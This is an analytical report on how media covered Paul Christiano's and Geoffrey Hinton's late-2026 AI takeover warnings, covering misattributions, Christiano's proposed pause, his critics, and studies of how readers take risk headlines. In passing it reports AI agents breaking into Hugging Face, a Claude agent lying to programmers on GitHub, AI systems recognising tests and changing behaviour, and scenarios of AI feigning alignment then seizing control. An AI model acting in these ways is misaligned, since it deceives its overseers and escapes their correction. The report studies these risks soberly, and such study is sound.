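| Sanganee, B.T., 13 November | Nobel Prize-winning professor warns: AI will kill us in three years | Christiano's, which Hinton draws on |
| Daily The Patriot, 14 November | AI could cause the end of humanity in the next 3 years, warns leading scientist | Hinton's, with Christiano "also" warning |
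| ZeroHedge, 14 November | "Godfather of AI" takes an 18-month warning to EU leaders | The summary quotes Christiano's lecture |
| Noude, La Nouvelle Tribune, 18 November | The "godfather" of AI warns of a risk of loss of control | Christiano's, which Hinton passed on |

These four articles and the 13 compared earlier make 17 that carried Christiano's forecast. Two of the 17 credited it to Hinton in the headline, and only Daily The Patriot also did so in the text. The Telegraph may be a third case. These numbers don't show that the mistake was common. The count is a minimum and includes no articles in German or Chinese, but the share may still be too high because the four extra articles were added because they feature Hinton.

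The headlines in La Nouvelle Tribune and ZeroHedge are arguably not wrong, since a person who passes on a warning is also warning people. That defence is weaker for Daily The Patriot, which presented the forecast as Hinton's own, and it fails for B.T., because neither man had said that AI will kill everyone in three years.

### What Hinton himself said in November

Hinton was giving warnings of his own throughout the month, so a headline about the "godfather of AI" was usually about something he had said. On 4 November, Antonelli (2026) reported for the Brazilian site Olhar Digital that Hinton had criticised technology executives and called for independent tests of AI models before their release. In the headline, *Pioneiro da IA diz que mundo estaria melhor sem inteligência artificial*, Hinton says that the world would be better off without AI, but other outlets included a "perhaps" in his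 statement.

The "Chernobyl" comparison came from an interview with the Guardian. Williams (2026) reports in *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence* that Hinton thought AI could cause a large accident within the next year, such as a temporary failure of financial systems or power grids. Hinton said he was not a catastrophist and that AI could also lead to a wonderful future. He expected people to find out within ten years, or sooner, whether they could manage the risks.

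The date and the degree of certainty varied here too. "By 2027" in Williams's headline could mean before the new year, less than eight weeks away, or at some point in 2027. RT en Español's *El 'padrino' de la IA* (2026) reported Hinton as saying that "we will see" a Chernobyl at the end of this year or next, while Williams used "could". RT published this on 8 November, the day before Christiano's first lecture, so its "godfather" headline can't be a misattribution.

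Hinton's Chernobyl differs from Christiano's takeover because people would still be in charge after a blackout and could restore the electricity, whereas a takeover, by Christiano's definition, would leave them unable to regain control. But the two warnings appeared within days of each other and covered similar periods, and both men used the word "accident". Hinton meant an accident that might happen within about a year. Christiano was referring to the most likely cause of death for most of his audience, and he gave no date for it. A reader who mixed up the two warnings could expect an AI accident to kill most people within a year, which neither man forecast.

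On Friday 13 November Hinton went to Dublin for an informal summit of EU leaders. Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026) described it as their first strategic discussion devoted to AI, and listed safety, cybersecurity and employment among the subjects Hinton would speak on. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, named Hinton and Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, as the two people briefing the leaders. Neither headline mentioned Hinton, nor did Euronews' headline, *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026). The summit reports covered Hinton as one topic among several, while the ZeroHedge and B.T. stories were entirely about his message.

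Hinton had said that he would give the leaders Christiano's 18-month forecast, but it is less certain whether he did. The next day, Burne (2026) summed up Hinton's message in the headline of an Irish Examiner article, *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*, as a warning of what could happen if people cannot control AI. The headline includes a condition but no date, so it is closer to what Hinton had been saying for years than to Christiano's forecast.

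Hinton repeated his views that week or the next in an interview with Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, which Channel 4 News published on 20 November. When Kennedy asked whether AI might really exterminate humanity, Hinton replied that there was "a significant chance of that", without giving a percentage, and that people could still do a lot to prevent it. He wanted to slow AI development and thought that systems able to build their own successors without human help were close.

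His best-known percentage is older. In December 2024, as Noude noted, Hinton put the risk of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%. Noude printed this directly after Christiano's September estimate of 15% over three years, and at a glance the two men seem to agree. But Hinton's period is ten times as long. If his risk were spread evenly, the share for any three years would be:

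1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.0% at the low end, and 1 − 0.8^(1/10) ≈ 2.2% at the high end

Extinction is also a narrower event than losing control, which explains part of the gap between these figures and 15%. Hinton may also have raised his estimate since 2024, given that he told the Toronto audience superintelligence was closer than he had believed. Still, readers who thought the three-year forecast was his would have come away with a far more alarming estimate than any he had published.

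### The "OpenAI board member" label

Most readers did not know Christiano's name, and only one of the 13 headlines compared earlier included it. Outlets relied on the fame of Hinton or OpenAI instead. Newsweek, Futurism, 24 Kanal, Developpez.com and The Next Web all mentioned an OpenAI board member in a headline.

This is a fair short form for his seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He used the same shorthand when he called his September text a statement on joining "the OpenAI board". It also discloses his connection to OpenAI, which readers might want to know about because he helps oversee the company's safety practices. BetaKit's "OpenAI Foundation board member" is more exact, but people who don't know that the Foundation controls the company may think it is a charity with little influence.

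| Label | Where it appeared | How accurate it is | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI board member | Headlines in Newsweek, Futurism, 24 Kanal and others | Fair shorthand | He helps run the company and may speak for it |
| OpenAI Foundation board member | BetaKit's headline; the texts of Constantin and Noude | Exact | He has a role at a nonprofit, perhaps a minor one |
| *Directivo* of OpenAI | RT en Español's headline on the lectures | Loose, since the Spanish word covers executives and board members | He is a manager at the company |
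| One of the leaders of OpenAI | 24 Kanal's picture caption | Misleading | He makes day-to-day decisions |
| The man from OpenAI | Spider's Web's headline | Vague | He works there, perhaps as a spokesman |
| Formerly of OpenAI | Field's pull quotes | True of his old job, but leaves out his current role | He has left and has no ties to the company |
| Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Sanganee and Daily The Patriot | Correct, but leaves out OpenAI | He is an independent researcher |

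Noude used two of these descriptions without making clear that they referred to the same person. Its article opens with an unnamed member of the Foundation's board and later introduces Christiano as a former OpenAI researcher.

Christiano was already publishing high estimates of AI risk in 2023, and he published his September figures on the day he joined OpenAI's board. This timing doesn't fit well with the impression "OpenAI board member" can give, that he learned something alarming on the board and decided to speak out. Some of the evidence he gave in November was also public, such as METR's findings, which Constantin lists among the things that changed his mind. He may have known more from his work on the safety committee, but the published quotations don't depend on it.

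Headline writers could just as accurately have called Christiano a "US government adviser", because he also advises CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. With that label, the same sentences would have sounded like a leak from Washington.

### The private-citizen statement

The Next Web is the only outlet known to have reported Christiano's statement that he was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin put this disclaimer in the first sentence under her headline and again in the text. The headline called him an OpenAI board member, but anyone who opened the article also saw the disclaimer. The description shown with shared links includes his estimate of about 10% but not the disclaimer, so the headline appeared without it on social networks.

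Most of the other outlets could not include the statement because they published before the podcast came out on 16 November. Noude wrote two days after the podcast but did not mention the statement. Reporters who covered only the lectures had a similar signal in the title of Christiano's September text, which called it a "personal statement".

The disclaimer matters more for Christiano's advice than for his probabilities. A board does not normally have an official estimate of the risk of an AI takeover, so few readers would take "about 10%" for a company position. But Christiano also told Patel that AI developers should immediately stop improving their training algorithms until their security was better. If he had been speaking for the board, which controls OpenAI, then the board would have been calling for the company to halt part of its central research, and that would have been much bigger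 news than one member's opinion.

According to Constantin, he admitted that few people shared this view. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he did not say what anyone at either company thought.

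## What did the coverage say of his reasons, his proposals and his critics?

Most articles reported Christiano's warning but little of his argument for it. He thinks AI may soon speed up its own development, that developers can't reliably control what they train, and that their security is too weak for them to stop safely if something goes wrong. He therefore wants them to stop improving their training algorithms now. BetaKit, Newsweek and The Next Web each reported part of this. Gizmodo and Futurism instead asked why someone with these views would help oversee OpenAI. No article seems to have quoted an expert who thought the danger was smaller than he did.

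### Why he expects trouble so soon

In his September statement, Christiano cited an OpenAI forecast that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. The loop in which AI improves AI could still break down, because improvements may become harder to find and experiments need scarce computing power. He called the evidence very uncertain but thought it suggested that the loop might be strong enough to overcome both obstacles.

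By November, Christiano was treating AI's recent results in mathematics as a precedent for what could happen in AI research. In BetaKit, Scott quoted him as calling October's surge of results "an extremely alarming warning shot" for many people. According to Constantin, he mentioned on the podcast hundreds of results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month.

Speed would be less of a worry if AI systems reliably did what their developers intend. At the October press briefing, which Scott also reported, Christiano said "we are not very good at directing the AI systems we create". His example was a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said this and similar incidents had caused "very small-scale harms", but much more powerful systems might cause irreversible ones. He attributed the problem to the reward-based training he had described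 in September.

The part of his argument that got the least attention was that if a company saw its models becoming dangerous and stopped work on them, a thief could continue with a copy. Constantin reported his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, reaching the messaging service Slack or OpenAI's shared code, with enough access to take most of the companies' algorithmic work.

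In Toronto, Christiano said governments could face the same trap. The United States might decide that further development was unsafe only after an adversary had the technology. It would then have to either continue development it considered dangerous or watch another country go ahead alone. Gibbs quoted him as calling this "one of the most likely ways" to end up in an extremely bad situation.

### What he wants developers to do

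On the podcast, Christiano proposed that companies stop improving their algorithms for pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and for reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage that follows. "I think they should stop that right now," he said, adding that they could resume once they were able to protect the results.

He singled out algorithms because they spread easily even without theft. Nobody can copy a building full of chips, but one employee may be able to explain a better training method to another.

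He said fixing security would take at least months, and possibly six to 12. He also sees about a 10% risk of a takeover in roughly that period, which helps to explain the words "right now". A company that waited for clear signs of danger before starting might not finish the repairs in time.

His proposal in the lectures was broader. Gibbs reported him saying that "our brakes are not good enough" may already be a fair description, and that developers should slow down until they have built better ones. By this he meant "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models", rather than giving up AI. He named competition as the obstacle, since each company reasons that if it doesn't build the next model, someone else will.

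The two proposals only partly overlap. Under the podcast's limit on algorithms, a company could still train GPT-7 with its existing methods. Under the lectures' limit on models, it could keep improving its algorithms on small models. Gibbs reported the limit on models and Constantin the limit on algorithms, so a reader needed both articles to see how much Christiano wanted to stop.

Mowshowitz changed the terms of the pause in his summary, where it lasts until "our security and alignment" are ready. In Constantin's article and in Patel's own summary of the podcast, it depends on security alone. Christiano estimated that security would take months, but alignment has no comparable timetable, and a pause that waited for it might last many years.

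In September he had also listed measures that would not require a halt. He wanted developers to publish evidence about the risks and about how well their precautions work, and to agree on common safety standards. He wrote that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would also take coordination within and between countries. News reports rarely mentioned these proposals, perhaps because they are not dramatic.

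### What each article included

The table covers ten of the 13 articles compared earlier.

| Article | Christiano's reasons and proposals | Criticism of him or his claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs, first article | Mentions the Hugging Face break-in and the need to be able to slow or stop AI | None |
| Scott | AI speeding up AI research; the mathematical results | None known |
| Gibbs, second article | AI that recognises tests; competition; theft; an immediate slowdown and no bigger models | None |
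| Wells, free part | His hope that governments will slow development | None |
| Dellinger | None | His board seat; a possible fundraising motive |
| Field | AI trained to score highly; the agent that deceived programmers on GitHub | None |
| Wilkins | None | His board seat |
| 24 Kanal | None | His board seat; a possible wish to distract the public |
| Constantin | Weak security; the mathematical results; a pause on training algorithms | His own admission that few people share his view |
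| EconoTimes | A definition of misalignment; unnamed "proactive steps" | None |

What writers left out depended partly on which lecture they had covered. The starkest sentences came in the first, and Dellinger and Wilkins both pointed readers to its recording. The second lecture was about self-improving AI and the third about governance, so reporters who followed those had more reasons and proposals to work with. But the first lecture was about alignment, and Field used an example to explain that problem, as Gizmodo and Futurism could have done.

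In EconoTimes, Mercer mentioned "proactive steps" in the headline and the text but named none, although Constantin had reported one the day before.

At least seven of the articles in the table quote no expert who thinks the risk is lower: both of Gibbs's and those by Field, Dellinger, Wilkins, 24 Kanal and EconoTimes. Dellinger quoted two other researchers, but both were very worried. None of the seven articles mentions asking OpenAI for comment, and neither OpenAI nor Christiano seems to have commented publicly on the coverage.

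The seven also leave out how much of the industry had already moved towards Christiano's view. In September Dario Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Someone who knew this would have found Christiano's alarm less eccentric, though the halt Christiano proposed went further than Amodei wanted.

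### Should he be on the board?

Dellinger wrote that a remark like the one about AI accidents makes you want to ask "why they are continuing to build the death machine". He ended by asking "At what point do you pull the lever?", a reference to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley. Wilkins asked why worried researchers don't spend "every waking hour ripping the wires out of the walls". In the film *Terminator 2*, the work of an engineer named Miles Dyson leads to the machines' attack on humanity. Wilkins compared Christiano to a Dyson who had learned this and kept going to the office.

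The comparison with Dyson is poor because Dyson builds the machine, while Christiano is not an OpenAI employee and sits on a committee that is supposed to restrain the people who build its AI. Dellinger's version is better. He told readers that Christiano had joined the board to help oversee safety, and argued that it was fair to expect "more than warnings and promises to improve oversight".

But Christiano had already offered more than that. Gibbs's report that he wanted an immediate slowdown and no bigger models appeared about ten and a half hours before Dellinger's article and four days before Wilkins's. By leaving out the proposals, both writers made his position look weaker than it was. Their objection still has some force, because proposing measures is different from acting, and Christiano has not said publicly what he would do if OpenAI ignored him.

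Dellinger also wrote that some of the researchers who give these warnings work for nonprofits that need money, and that urgency helps with fundraising. He added that it might be too cynical to focus only on that motive. The point applies to Christiano, who runs a nonprofit. But he was publishing high estimates of the risk years before he joined the board, and a halt to algorithmic research would be costly for the company he helps oversee. He also told a reader on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a major topic, that he owns no OpenAI shares.

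In a short explanation of why he joined, Christiano wrote that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", and that companies can do a lot to improve matters without waiting for anyone else. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that they can verify. The OpenAI Foundation said it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" and called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

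Wilkins wrote that Christiano's remarks would be "right at home" on LessWrong and made less sense from someone in his position. In September, LessWrong readers had argued about his appointment in more depth than any of the news articles did. One of them had resigned over it from Constellation, a centre for AI safety researchers. The commenter argued that AI companies had captured much of the safety field over the past decade, and that ties to OpenAI had led researchers, including Christiano, to act with less integrity. The commenter took the appointment as a commitment not to speak honestly about AI companies.

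Another reader defended a division of labour in which some researchers give up speaking freely so they can influence powerful organisations from inside, while others keep their independence. A third asked why anyone should have to choose.

Christiano's November warning is evidence against the prediction that he would go quiet. Two months after joining, he said publicly that OpenAI and its competitors should halt part of their central research. But he was criticising the whole industry, and a better test would be whether he speaks out against a decision by OpenAI's management that he thinks is dangerous.

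One specific reason to doubt that Christiano would speak out was the standard exit agreement he signed when he left OpenAI in 2021, which included a promise not to disparage the company. He did not discuss the agreement publicly until a reader asked him about it in September 2026, when he confirmed that he had signed it and gave a long explanation. The reader who had been most troubled by his silence found the explanation fairly reasonable.

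The value of his seat also depends on what the Safety and Security Committee can do. Under an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general, quoted in the same discussion, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. One reader objected that most of the danger comes from training models and using them internally, before any release.

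That objection fits Christiano's own scenario, which in Häggström's retelling begins with AI agents taking control of the company that built them. The quoted passage refers to safety measures in general, so the committee may have some power over internal use too, but its only example is a release. Neither Dellinger nor Wilkins mentioned the committee's powers, though these bear directly on whether Christiano has any power to act.

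### Doubts about the danger

One doubt concerns the first step of his argument, that AI will rapidly speed up AI research. Patel discussed several possible obstacles with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. One is that AI systems improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as writing formal mathematical proofs, while developers may need a long and expensive experiment to find out whether a new training method works. Progress may also depend on data from human experts, which AI can't simply produce for itself.

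This seems the most serious objection to using mathematics as a precedent. Christiano accepts part of it. He too called machine learning messier than mathematics, but he pointed to the money and attention that machine learning attracts. The disagreement is therefore about how much the obstacles will slow progress, and nobody has yet measured that well.

Other critics doubt that AI would turn on people. A week after the podcast, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, mocked "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In its worse ending, a superintelligent AI brings prosperity and appears aligned, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker noted that 2027, which the authors had considered the most likely year, was about six weeks away, but acknowledged that their median dates were later.

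Steven Pinker was renewing an argument from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He wrote there that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end and does not bring a desire for power with it. In his view, people have that desire because they evolved in competition with one another, and engineers need not build it into a machine. He also thought that engineers would test a powerful system before putting it in charge of anything important.

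Hinton started from much the same premise in Toronto when he said that being intelligent is different from wanting what people want. Pinker concludes that a clever machine need not be hostile, while Hinton concludes that it need not be friendly. The important question is therefore which goals training produces. Christiano answers that agents trained to maximize reward may seek power because it helps them get more reward, even without an inborn desire for power.

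The Claude agent that deceived programmers on GitHub is some evidence for Christiano's warning, since it lied to complete a task even though nobody had made it want to lie. But a takeover would require far more than one deceptive agent. On testing, Christiano replies that AI systems can recognise a test and change their behaviour.

Pinker was arguing with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the scenario. Alexander had challenged him to a public debate, and Pinker declined because he thought debates were a poor way to find the truth. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that he agreed about debates but considered Pinker's writing on AI "dishonorable".

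The journalist Carl Franzen (2026) made a more optimistic argument in September, in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. He thought that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. If he was wrong, he argued, people could fight back with similarly powerful AI systems on their side. He worried more about people using AI to hurt each other.

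His first claim is weak, because it assumes the link between intelligence and good values that both Pinker and Hinton reject. The second is stronger, but it depends on developers aligning at least some of their most powerful systems. If companies train all these systems in similar ways, the ones that people rely on for defence may have the same faults as the others.

The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry. Companies may well benefit from seeming to own something immensely powerful, but the idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. That motive also explains Christiano's proposals less well, since few companies would advertise themselves by calling for a halt to their own research.

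The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he had joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried to be. He reasoned that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average, so the subject deserved attention even from people who were unsure about the risk. The same reasoning supports better security at AI companies, which is useful whatever the exact probability, but it is less decisive for a pause, which has large drawbacks of its own.

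### Doubts about the pause

People who shared much of Christiano's concern disagreed about stopping AI development. At the end of November, Amodei wrote that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can make it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

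In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) quoted this passage and disagreed with it. He wanted a pause on AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious about negotiating. He thought making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead over China allows. He would resume research, as slowly as possible, only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race ahead.

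Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, raised the most direct objection in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026). He thought it would be a "blunder" to halt progress and then resume later in a worse position. He preferred "pacing", meaning faster or slower progress depending on how well security and institutions are coping, but conceded that nobody yet knew how to put it into practice.

Christiano's proposal partly answers this objection. The pause would end when companies had fixed their security, so their research would be harder to steal once they resumed. They might lose some of their lead in the meantime, but the trade could still be worthwhile if competitors rely heavily on leaked or stolen American methods, because the pause would slow them too. Competitors that mostly develop their own methods would catch up.

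Two commentators who responded to the podcast sided with Christiano. Häggström endorsed the warning and said that listening to the interview "borders on the obligatory" for anyone wanting to understand the situation. He described the proposal as a pause on "certain kinds of algorithmic progress" until security improves. Mowshowitz wrote that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, and that progress had been faster than even people like himself had expected.

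Both had long been worried, and Häggström had written the week before that he was shortening his own forecasts. They already accepted most of the argument, so their support was less useful to readers than the detail they provided. Häggström's short post explained the case for a pause better than most news articles.

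## What do studies show about how readers take such headlines and numbers?

No known study has measured how the November coverage affected readers' beliefs, but there is research on similar headlines and forecasts. People who read about AI catastrophe become slightly more willing to believe AI could cause one, without clearly worrying less about the harm AI does now. A misleading headline can distort what readers remember of an accurate article. Readers also disagree widely about what "likely" means, and even about what a percentage refers to. Much of this research is about burglary, health, rain or climate, so applying it to an AI takeover involves some guesswork.

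### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics often argue that warnings like Christiano's draw attention away from existing problems, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated possible effects of AI.

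In the first and third experiments, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, but the 0.31-point rise on it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

The strongest sign of distraction came in the second experiment. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after the same adjustment. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. People thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

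The November headlines may therefore have made readers a little more worried about AI catastrophe and probably didn't make them care less about deepfakes or lost jobs. But Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite all their headlines in the style of the New York Times, which is calmer than Futurism's. They also compared different kinds of story, so their results don't show whether a wrong date or a missing condition affects readers.

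Online surveys also can't show how warnings affect governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the experiments as evidence that talk of catastrophe does not distract individuals, but leaves open whether it changes what institutions fund and regulate. That question matters because Hinton said he would take Christiano's forecast to EU leaders, who have limited time for AI.

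Another version of the criticism is that talk of catastrophe attracts investment by making AI sound powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry.

### Whom do such warnings persuade?

The closest thing to a study of the Toronto audience is a paper from Harvard, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which compares 89 people's answers before and after a talk and discussion on AI risk. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less.

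A 90-minute event can evidently change people's views a lot, at least for an evening. But the Harvard audience had chosen to attend, and half of them already put the risk at 50% or more, so they were not typical newspaper readers. The question they answered also included a condition much like the one on Christiano's 50% estimate. A headline saying that a Harvard audience put the risk at 70% would leave out that condition, the same mistake some outlets made with his figure.

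Readers' reactions also depend on who gives the warning. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The label "OpenAI board member" may likewise have made the November warning more credible to some readers and less credible to others.

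Engagious also found that people supported six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds generally, exaggerated headlines do little to win support for regulation, because many people already support it.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, go further and argue that campaigners should talk less about extinction. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that unemployment, damaged relationships and mental health arouse more concern. Two of their reasons are that people avoid thinking about death and that extinction stories contain nothing about the reader personally. Newsweek's headline about the "most likely reason you will die" does address the reader personally, but it probably also makes people more likely to avoid the subject. However, the researchers wanted to mobilise the public, and a message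 can do that without informing people well.

### What the polls can show

Many Americans were worried before Christiano spoke in Toronto. Quinnipiac University's national poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Two weeks earlier, Common Dreams had given a lower figure in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). In an April 2026 King's College London survey of 2,000 people in Britain, 41% said they were afraid of AI and 24% thought it was positive for humanity.

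These percentages are shares of respondents, not estimates of how likely a takeover is. Someone who thinks a takeover has a 1% chance may still be very concerned, because the result would be so bad. Headline writers also blur the difference between believing that something could happen and being terrified of it. Futurism reported a Politico poll in September under the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, although in the site's own summary Landymore (2026) described people who believed that AI could destroy humanity.

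The Quinnipiac results also fit what Engagious found about policy. Making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, had 86% support, while 73% were concerned about human survival. At least 13% therefore supported the standards without saying they were concerned. On the pace of development, 47% preferred to slow down, and 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, puts the same preference for slowing AI over stopping it in its headline.

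Two other results suggest how readers might have received a warning from someone at OpenAI. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals concerned about that possibility rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

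All these polls came before the lectures. To detect an effect of the November coverage, a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after it, and even then it would be hard to rule out other news from the same weeks as the cause of any change. Opinion may also move slowly. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53% in September, little changed from Quinnipiac's poll in March, despite alarming incidents over the summer.

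### Misleading headlines above accurate articles

Several of the November headlines were worse than the articles under them. The best-known research on such headlines is *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), by Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues. According to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, they gave 51 Australian undergraduates invented news stories, including one about burglaries that had risen slightly in the short term but fallen substantially over the long term. Some students saw a headline about the long-term fall, and others saw one saying that burglaries were going up. In a quiz afterwards, the first group averaged 58% and the second 46%.

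Gizmodo's alternative title is a close parallel. It said a takeover "could be months away", which was accurate but a minor point, and Dellinger's article also gave Christiano's three-year estimates. If the Australian result carries over, readers who came through that title would have remembered "months away" better than the three-year estimates, even if they read the whole article.

An accurate article can limit the damage done by a misleading headline. StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014) quotes a New Yorker article on the same experiments, which reported that readers of factual stories still drew sound conclusions because the headline was so obviously off that they corrected for it. Readers of B.T. could have done the same, since its text was much more careful than its headline. Futurism's article also attributed the "dead or enslaved" sentence to Christiano in its text,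 so even careful readers could not have used the article to correct the error.

In a second experiment, 47 students saw a crime story with a photograph of one person involved and a headline about another. A headline about the culprit made them view even a pictured victim less favourably. Because the researchers measured how much students liked a face, the result doesn't show whether articles that mixed up Hinton and Christiano would make readers misremember who said what.

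Both experiments were small, and the students, who knew they were in a study, probably read more attentively than people do on a phone. Many people read only the headline, so the accurate article doesn't affect what they believe.

A headline can mislead just by leaving something out. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* counts a headline as exaggerated if it lacks qualifying information, even when every word is accurate. By that standard, a headline that gives the coin flip without the condition "if developers go as fast as they can" is exaggerated.

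### Where exaggeration begins

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, found that much of the exaggeration in science news, which people usually blame on journalists, was already in the universities' own press releases. They compared 462 releases from 20 British universities with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper in one of three ways.

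| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, if the release did | News stories that had it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers more direct than the paper's | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation described as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Results from animals or cells applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Because the study was observational, it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Scientists may have told reporters the same things by telephone, for example. But the differences are large, and most of the stories probably drew on the releases.

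Christiano's lecture took the place of a press release in November, and it did not contain the worst errors. Wilkins introduced two of them at Futurism, and 24 Kanal copied one. In that respect, the coverage resembles the last column of the table, where reporters went beyond a more careful source.

Another finding was that caveats were rare in the press releases, but a story was much more likely to include one if the release did. Coverage of Christiano's remark fits this pattern. He gave the condition in the same sentence as "something like a coin flip", and most outlets that reported the remark kept some version of it. The three-year period was not in that sentence and was more easily left out. Speakers can't control headlines, but they can make the number, the period and the condition harder to separate by putting them in one short sentence.

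Sumner and colleagues also checked whether exaggerated press releases get more news coverage. For each of the three kinds of exaggeration, exaggerated releases led to at least one news story about seven percentage points more often than the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Releases with a caveat about cause and effect were picked up at least as often as those without one. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to be careful, but the researchers measured coverage by journalists, and readers may still click more on an alarming headline.

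Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that press releases overstated causal claims less often after the 2014 study appeared.

### "High risk" without a number

Christiano's opening claim in Toronto, that there is "a high risk" of a takeover, contains no number, and neither do several of the articles based on it. Climate researchers have studied how readers interpret such phrases, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a fixed vocabulary for probabilities. In its reports, "very likely" means a chance above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

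Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, showed 223 people at the University of Illinois sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the writers had meant. Only 3% of those who saw the sentences without the IPCC's definitions gave a range for "very likely" that fell wholly within the IPCC's, compared with 6% of those who could open a table of the definitions at any time. Budescu and colleagues call this an "illusion of communication", because each reader assumes that everyone else understands the word the same way.

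Budescu later led a larger study with more than 11,000 volunteers in 24 countries. Fordham University, where he works, reported that most people took "very likely" to mean about 70%. They generally read probable events as less probable than the scientists meant, and improbable ones as more probable. Printing the numbers beside the words raised the share of people who understood the terms as intended from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. It also made answers in different languages more alike, which would have been useful for Christiano's warning, since it appeared in at least eight languages.

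"High risk" is harder to interpret than "likely" because it can refer to how bad an event would be as well as how probable it is. Avalanche forecasters have the same problem. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" in an avalanche warning to mean a chance of 50% or less, and one put it as low as eight slopes in 100. The researchers suggest that some forecasters may consider even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche high, which makes sense if a mistake could kill someone.

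On the podcast, Christiano used "pretty severe" for a risk of roughly 10%. American intelligence agencies have guidelines for such phrases, which *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested on 924 people. Under those guidelines, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. An intelligence analyst who agreed with Christiano's estimate could therefore correctly report that a takeover within a year was very unlikely, while a newspaper could correctly report that the risk was severe. Few readers would guess that both reports described the same number.

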